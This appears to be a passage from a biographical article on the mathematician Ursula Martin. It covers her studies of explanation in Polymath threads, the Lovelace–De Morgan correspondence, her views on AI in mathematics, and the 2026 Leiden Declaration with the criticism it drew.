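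The authors searched the threads for words such as "because", "since", "so" and "understand". They found 243 instances and judged that 176 of them involved explanation. To find explanations that lacked such words, they also drew 74 comments at random and discarded the 13 that contained any. They classed 13 of the remaining 61 as explanations.

| Conjecture | Main result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics contains explanation | About 37% of comments | Supported |
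| All explanations answer why-questions | 99% of the 176 | Supported |
| Explanation mainly appeals to a higher level of generality | 2% of the 176 | Rejected |
| Every explanation is trace, strategic or deep | 69%, 24% and 6%, with 1% none of these | Supported |
| Explanations contain purposive elements, such as goals and abilities | 23% of 485 labels | Supported |
| Explanations occur in many mathematical contexts | Seven contexts, with proof at 18% | Supported |

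The fourth conjecture comes from research on medical software that had to justify its conclusions to doctors. A trace explanation sets out the steps of the reasoning, a strategic one gives the reasons for choosing those steps, and a deep one connects the result to what the listener already knows.

The first result challenges philosophers such as Michael Resnik, David Kushner and Mark Zelcer, who had argued that explanation plays little part in mathematical practice. The 37% is probably too high, because the calculation assumes that each of the 243 indicator words was in a different comment. Only 18% of comments in the random sample contained one, and using that share lowers the estimate to about 30%, which is still substantial. A sceptic could reply that only deep explanations count. Martin and her co-authors answered that they had found enough of those too, though there were only 11 among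 the 176.

The 99% figure overstates the support for why-questions. Hardly any participants had asked "why?", so the researchers had to supply the question themselves, which is possible for almost any reason someone gives. In their conclusion, they therefore claim only "modest support" for Bas van Fraassen, the philosopher who proposed the theory.

The rejected conjecture underlies the two best-known theories of mathematical explanation. Mark Steiner held that a proof explains when it depends on a property that distinguishes an object from related ones, and Philip Kitcher held that explanations unify many results under a few patterns of argument. The random sample gave the conjecture more support, but only 3 of its 13 explanations appealed to something more general. The result counts mainly against Steiner, because Kitcher's theory concerns finished proofs, and Martin and her co-authors had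 not expected to find his kind of explanation in a live conversation.

All these figures depend on the coders' judgement. At first the three authors disagreed about whether comments explained a claim or only justified it, and they sometimes contradicted their own earlier decisions. They revised the categories, reported that the disagreements then disappeared, and left Pease to do the complete coding. The paper gives no numerical measure of agreement, but the authors published their annotated data, so others can check the coding.

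### Volunteers who work in public

People who join a public blog may not behave like mathematicians in general. They know that strangers are reading, and the Polymath rules ask them to be polite and to post quickly. A few participants can also dominate, as in the first Mini-Polymath, where two people wrote 18% of the posts. In 2013 Martin and Pease called it an open question whether online mathematics was representative, but said it was certainly one real kind of mathematical activity, with many users and published theorems.

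Pease and colleagues argued for using Olympiad problems on the grounds that many professional mathematicians have a background in the contest. Of the 36 people who won a Fields Medal between 1978 and 2014, 14 had competed in it. But unlike in research, everyone working on an Olympiad problem knows that a fairly short solution exists. Tao, a former competitor, has said that research also takes broad knowledge of the field and long, sustained effort. A thread that reached a solution in 74 minutes can show little of either. The full Polymath projects would be better evidence. About half of those begun by 2019 led to significant progress.

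The authors recommended interviewing participants afterwards and comparing the threads with mathematicians' letters and with transcripts of face-to-face work. As part of the fellowship, Lorenzo Lane observed mathematicians working together in person at research institutes, and in 2015 he and Martin wrote a report on collaboration at the Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge.

### Modelling a conversation

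Martin and her colleagues also wanted to represent such conversations in a form that a computer could process. Proof assistants need formal input, but much of what mathematicians say to each other is not a step in a proof. They may suggest a strategy, doubt that it will work, or draw an analogy with another problem.

The team started from Inference Anchoring Theory, a method that the argumentation researchers Chris Reed and Katarzyna Budzynska had developed for ordinary debates. It connects what people say to the logical relations between their claims. Suppose Bob makes a claim, Wilma asks "Why?" and Bob makes a second claim. Wilma's question shows that Bob means the second claim to support the first, although he never says so. *Argumentation theory for mathematical argument* (Corneli, Martin and colleagues, 2018) added a layer for the mathematical objects under discussion and the relations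 between them. In Jerzy's case, a model would need the line and the half-line as well as the claims about them, since the whole dispute came from confusing the two.

Corneli and colleagues applied the extended language to a school-level problem from a lecture by Gowers, a MathOverflow discussion and Mini-Polymath conversations. They compared it with the structured proofs of the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, which arrange an argument as a strict hierarchy of smaller results. Lamport wanted to change how people write proofs, partly to expose errors. The extended language instead describes how people already work, and Corneli and colleagues argued that it therefore gives a more natural picture of how people arrive at a proof.

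The prototype was limited to representation. The researchers tested whether the language could capture real examples in a form accessible to computer reasoning, and judged it satisfactory. They described it as groundwork for future systems that would collaborate with mathematicians and students. In a related project, Pease and other colleagues turned Lakatos's patterns into the rules of a dialogue game. Software ran this model, following the moves and calculating which parts of the proof or theory the players currently accepted.

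### Big Proof and the impact of mathematics

In the summer of 2017, Big Proof, a major programme on computer proof at the Isaac Newton Institute, brought the fellowship's concerns to a wider audience. The University of Edinburgh calls it a landmark, "credited with shifting the dial" on how mathematicians think about using computation in proof. The university does not say who credits it, and many other things have changed mathematicians' minds since. A second meeting followed in Edinburgh in May 2019.

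When the fellowship was extended in 2018, Martin took up two new questions, according to the grant record, UKRI's *Extension*. The first was how to give mathematicians the benefits of computer proof while shielding them from its complexity, which had also been the aim of her work with Maple. She proposed "f-abstracts" to link formal and informal proofs, and hoped to use the techniques in teaching through a partnership with Maplesoft, which makes Maple. The second question was how to evaluate the impact of foundational research, including its cultural value.

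Martin had already begun studying the second question with Laura Meagher. Their 2017 paper, *Slightly dirty maths*, used material that universities had submitted to the 2014 Research Excellence Framework, the national assessment of research, which for the first time asked for evidence of benefits outside universities. Meagher and Martin found that mathematics has its effects through several mechanisms, and that work across disciplines, lasting relationships with users and a long-term view are especially important. Because universities chose which cases to submit and picked successes, the material can show how mathematics became useful in those cases, but not how often similar efforts failed.

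Several responses to a 2017 consultation on the assessment cited the study, as did the Bond Review. According to the University of Edinburgh, the review led to a substantial increase in British funding for mathematics.

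## History of computing and views on artificial intelligence

### The dispute over Ada Lovelace

Martin's fellowship on mathematical collaboration also funded research on the partnership between Ada Lovelace and Charles Babbage in the 1840s. In 1843 Lovelace translated Luigi Menabrea's account of the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Babbage designed but never built, and added long notes of her own. A table in the notes sets out, step by step, how the engine would calculate a Bernoulli number, one of a sequence of fractions that appear in many formulas for sums. People often call the table the first computer program, but historians have long disagreed about whether Lovelace knew enough mathematics to have helped write it.

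The case against Lovelace's mathematical ability comes mainly from Dorothy Stein's 1985 biography. Stein took the elementary errors and frequent questions in Lovelace's letters to her tutor, the mathematician Augustus De Morgan, as evidence of a weak grasp of the subject. Other writers followed Stein. Allan Bromley, a specialist on Babbage, was fairly neutral about Lovelace in 1982, but in 1990 he wrote that she lacked the knowledge to program the engine. De Morgan had thought much better of her. In 1844 he told her mother that a young man who showed the same powers before going to Cambridge might have become "an original mathematical investigator, perhaps of first rate eminence".

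Before *The Lovelace–De Morgan mathematical correspondence* (Hollings, Martin and Rice, 2017), no historian of mathematics had studied the letters between Lovelace and De Morgan in detail. Sixty-three letters survive, from about July 1840 to January 1842, and they amount to a correspondence course in algebra and calculus. Many have no year, and Lovelace sometimes got the day of the week wrong. The Bodleian Library did not take the mathematics into account when it catalogued the letters in the 1970s. Hollings and his co-authors did, and found that some letters were in the wrong place.

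One of these was important to Stein's argument. It bears the date 27 November, and Stein assigned it to 1842, less than a year before Lovelace's paper came out. In it Lovelace is stuck on an exercise, which asks her to show that

φ(x + y) + φ(x − y) = 2φ(x)φ(y)

holds when φ(x) = ½(aˣ + a⁻ˣ). This only requires substitution, after which both sides come to ½(aˣ + a⁻ˣ)(aʸ + a⁻ʸ). Lovelace had misread the question and was looking for the general solution. After two years with De Morgan, such a failure would have been damning. But the letter belongs to a run of six about the same chapter of De Morgan's algebra textbook, and De Morgan dated one of his replies 14 November 1840. Lovelace therefore wrote it about four months into the course.

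Lovelace's letter of 10 November 1840, which began this exchange, shows why judging her by her mistakes alone is misleading. She got a derivative wrong, suspected a misprint in the book, and admitted that she only half understood the chapter on functions. But she also objected to De Morgan's proof of the binomial theorem, which expands (1 + x)ⁿ as a sum of powers of x. De Morgan had proved it for whole-number n, then relied on a principle that algebraic results of this kind must hold for fractions and negative numbers if they hold for whole numbers. Lovelace thought this "somewhat a large" assumption, and more in need of proof than many things mathematicians prove with great care.

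De Morgan insisted on the principle, which many British algebraists of the time accepted, but her doubt was sound. With n = −1 and −x in place of x, the theorem gives 1/(1 − x) = 1 + x + x² + …. At x = 2 the left side is −1, while the sum on the right grows without limit. Three years later William Rowan Hamilton discovered the quaternions, a system of numbers in which i·j = k but j·i = −k. Ordinary numbers give the same product in either order, so this law did not carry over to the quaternions.

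Hollings and colleagues did not excuse all of Lovelace's mistakes. In September 1841, near the end of the course, she still took tan θ = b/a to mean that sin θ = b and cos θ = a. They conceded that she never fully overcame her difficulties with algebra, which they attributed to an earlier education that had barely included it. They also avoided giving her too much credit for suggesting that algebra might extend to three dimensions and then "into some unknown region", which sounds like a prediction of Hamilton's discovery. De Morgan had already raised the three-dimensional case in an article she was reading, so only the further step was hers.

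Hollings and colleagues concluded that by the beginning of 1842 Lovelace had a solid grounding in several areas of university-level mathematics, enough to contribute to the 1843 paper. She was probably not ready for research, though she might have been after another year or two, and there is no evidence that she ever created original mathematics. These findings do not establish who wrote which part of the paper, which Hollings and colleagues treated as a collaboration. Babbage recalled that he had done the algebra for the Bernoulli numbers and that Lovelace had found a serious mistake in it. The three authors also wrote a popular book, *Ada Lovelace: The Making of a Computer Scientist* (2018).

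### Archives and exhibitions

The same fellowship funded interviews with women who had worked or studied at Oxford's Computing Laboratory between the 1950s and the 1990s. The science writer Georgina Ferry conducted the interviews and wrote about them in *Women’s Stories from the Computer Room*, an article for the Institute of Mathematics and its Applications. Eleanor Dodson, for example, wrote programs for working out the structure of insulin. Her group had the laboratory's computer for two full nights a week, and anyone who wanted a result had to stay up for it. Women were common among the staff but less so among the research students. Only about ten of the roughly 80 who studied numerical analysis there up to 1987 were women.

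In 2022 Martin's project turned to Babbage's manuscripts, which it catalogued and digitised. According to the History of Science Museum's *The Babbage Archive Project*, Harry Wilmot Buxton collected the manuscripts, and his granddaughter deposited them in Oxford in 1939.

Some of Babbage's plans also appeared in September 2022 in "Imagining AI", a set of displays that Martin put together at the museum and the Bodleian Library. Other exhibits included Lovelace's table, the programming pioneer Christopher Strachey's notes on computer poetry and draughts, and the "reasoning piano", a logic machine that Stanley Jevons built in the 1860s. Martin had planned a much larger display, but the pandemic prevented it.

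### Statements on artificial intelligence

Martin wrote about thinking machines in *Thinking Saltmarshes*, a short essay published on the website Edge in 2015. She describes a walk at dusk across a marsh and a wide bay, guided by stepping stones, the remains of old salmon nets and a church tower. She compares these marks to a slow conversation between people who never met, in which the tides and the wildlife also take part. A machine could accompany the walker as a robot companion, or supply directions and nature notes, but Martin is more interested in the idea that a "thinking machine" might be a concept for understanding how people, nature and technology together shape a coast, rather than a replacement for an individual. She suggests calling this a "landscape machine", by analogy with the social machine. The essay ends with a walk taken for its own sake, which she thinks would be a real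 challenge for a thinking machine.

When "Imagining AI" opened, Martin discussed AI outside mathematics in the University of Oxford interview *AI is not all killer robots. It is far more dangerous*. The headline is stronger than her argument, which was that AI already affects everyone's life in ordinary ways, and that people who associate it with science fiction may think it has nothing to do with them. She also called AI "very useful", according to a reprint of the interview by its author, Whitebloom.

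Since then she has concentrated on AI in mathematics. Her Leverhulme fellowship, from 2024 to 2026, is for a project called "Bringing artificial intelligence to mathematical practice", according to Wadham College's *Professor Ursula Martin is awarded a Leverhulme Emeritus Fellowship* (2024). She has approached the subject historically. In a talk at the Isaac Newton Institute on 1 May 2025, Martin (2025) asked why mathematicians had taken up some earlier uses of computers and not others, and considered technical, social and economic reasons. She also asked what historians could contribute while the subject was changing so quickly.

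Two months later, AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) recounts that mathematicians who had dismissed the models as too unreliable began to experiment with them and found that they could help with new research as well as puzzles.

Martin returned to the subject in a talk in Edinburgh on 19 January 2026, *Will machines change pure mathematics?* In the abstract, Martin (2026) called the recent advances "astonishing". She wrote that people without expertise were producing formal proofs in Lean, and that language models under expert guidance were producing "credible, if derivative, research papers". She also noted the huge amounts of computing power and energy required, and an "unfamiliar and exuberant level of hype" from well-funded start-ups that claimed to "solve mathematics".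 Her historical example was the early development of computational group theory, which is close to the work that began her own career in computing.

The best work could soon no longer fairly be called "derivative". In May, *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported that mathematicians were starting to see glimpses of original thought, such as surprising connections between subfields. The same month, OpenAI announced that AI had solved the unit distance problem, a famous question about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In September AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. In November it proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) cites Levent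 Alpöge's announcement of the proof on 20 November. In Martin's own field, Su and Xia used GPT-6 in October to obtain results on finite groups that settle a version of her theorem on p-groups, which she and Helleloid had left open.

These results do not show that Martin misjudged the papers, because she was describing work that already existed in January, not predicting a limit. Her complaint about hype has held up better than her use of the word "derivative". In June, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said in Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics* that the results start-ups rushed to announce were mostly correct but "not very interesting".

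### The Leiden Declaration

Martin's January abstract raised questions about funding, governance and the future of the profession, which are also central to the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*. The idea for the declaration came up in a pub during a conference in Cambridge, according to Cursor's *Mathematicians warn about the dangers of AI in a declaration*. There, Martin, the mathematician Michael Harris and the anthropologist Rodrigo Ochigame decided to hold a workshop at the next conference they would all attend, in Leiden in September 2025. About 60 researchers and policymakers came. Jim Portegies, a mathematician at Eindhoven, then guided a group of sixteen through the drafting, and they published the text on 2 June 2026.

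The authors base their recommendations on five values:

- Proof gives the highest degree of certainty and also explains why a result is true.
- Specific people take credit for a result and answer for its correctness.
- Anyone with the necessary training can check an argument, without proprietary knowledge or equipment.
- Mathematicians judge work by shared standards of depth, difficulty and significance.
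- Mathematicians develop expert understanding and choose the direction of their own research.

They argue that AI threatens all five, and that the effects are often worst for students and people early in their careers. AI can produce plausible arguments that are wrong, and reviewers struggle to tell them from real proofs. Formal proof reduces this problem but does not remove it, because someone still has to check that the formal statement means what people think it means. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers gives 2 − 3 = 0, so a formula copied carelessly from paper can become a different claim, and the computer will check the proof of that claim instead.

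Other threats concern credit and control. Models draw on published mathematics but often fail to cite it, and companies have trained many of them in breach of copyright or on material whose licences did not anticipate such use. Companies may also keep their methods private. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its system AlphaProof had solved three competition problems, but the methods did not appear in a peer-reviewed journal until more than a year later, according to Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*. Mathematicians who depend on commercial systems may become less equal, since some can afford better tools than others, and may lose influence over which problems receive attention. A company may prefer a problem that shows off its model to one that would lead to new ideas. The authors also raise the concern that mathematicians may unintentionally contribute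 to the use of AI in warfare and mass surveillance.

The recommendations, of which *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) counts 23, differ by audience:

- **Mathematicians** should disclose their use of AI, credit earlier work and take responsibility for any significant recommendations they make as reviewers. They should also consider whether protecting the values above is worth a delay in obtaining results.
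- **Institutions and funders** should strengthen peer review and support research that does not depend on companies.
- **Governments** should regulate the AI industry and invest in public computing infrastructure, so that academics can compete.
- **Companies** should cite the human work behind their results and follow the Declaration's principles.

According to Ochigame, disclosure is probably the easiest of these to put into practice, whereas regulation depends on governments. Ochigame considered the demands on companies the most important, because the work of mathematicians who never meant to contribute to AI is being used for it without their consent.

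The International Mathematical Union (IMU), the main international organisation for mathematics, endorsed the Leiden Declaration on the day it was published, as Sorger (2026) told the union's member organisations in *The IMU endorses the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*. More than 130 people had signed the declaration by then. By mid-November the count on its *Signatories* page was 4,443.

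The Declaration is not a reliable guide to Martin's personal opinions. Harris wrote on his blog, Silicon Reckoner, that the authors' relations to AI were "extremely varied", and according to Ochigame they published only once they had reached full consensus. The text therefore contains what all sixteen could accept, and any of them might have taken a stronger position alone. In a modest comment to the New York Times, Martin said that the Declaration aimed to "frame the conversation about future directions". Wadham College's *The Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics is published* (2026) also quotes this remark.

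### Criticism and later initiatives

David Bachman, a mathematics professor, argued in *The Leiden Declaration* (2026) that the Declaration's recommendations protect the culture of mathematics more than its values. He welcomed the demand that AI developers cite their sources, but doubted that it would preserve credit for human work. Mathematicians cite the results they use directly, not the older results on which those depend. As AI proofs build on other AI proofs, he argued, human contributions will become less visible even if every citation is correct. He thought that faster progress might simply require accepting this.

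He also asked what should happen when a computer has verified a proof that no human can understand. His example was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis whose shortest version runs to ten billion lines, which would take over 300 years to read at one line a second. The hypothesis has since been proved, but the question remains for other theorems. Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups would already take about sixteen months to read at that speed without a break. The Declaration offers some guidance, since it accepts very long arguments and also expects proofs to provide understanding. In Bachman's view, however, it does not say what to do when a proof is correct but provides no understanding.

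Weinreich (2026), in *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics*, attacked the Declaration from the other side of the debate, calling for total opposition to AI in mathematics. He described it as an opt-in statement that leaves its signatories "generous room for interpretation". It is loose partly because its sixteen authors held such different views that they could hardly have agreed on a ban.

Christoph Sorger, the Union's secretary general, wrote in the column accompanying the endorsement that he did not expect every colleague to agree with every sentence, and that the early reactions showed why the text was useful. He was defending the Declaration as a way to start a discussion, which leaves Bachman's question about proofs that nobody understands unanswered.

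Wadham College notes that the Declaration reflects the technology of May 2026. As AI advanced, mathematicians soon organised again. On 9 September more than 100 of them launched the Association for Human Mathematics to protect human mathematicians from the threats of AI. Two days later, Tao (2026) announced a separate declaration by 25 Fields Medal winners, including himself, and invited others to sign it as they had signed the Leiden Declaration. According to Howlett, in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, the new declaration came a week after the Navier–Stokes result and reflected alarm at a "severe misalignment" between the technology industry and mathematics. On 21 September nine leading mathematicians set up a group to advise companies.
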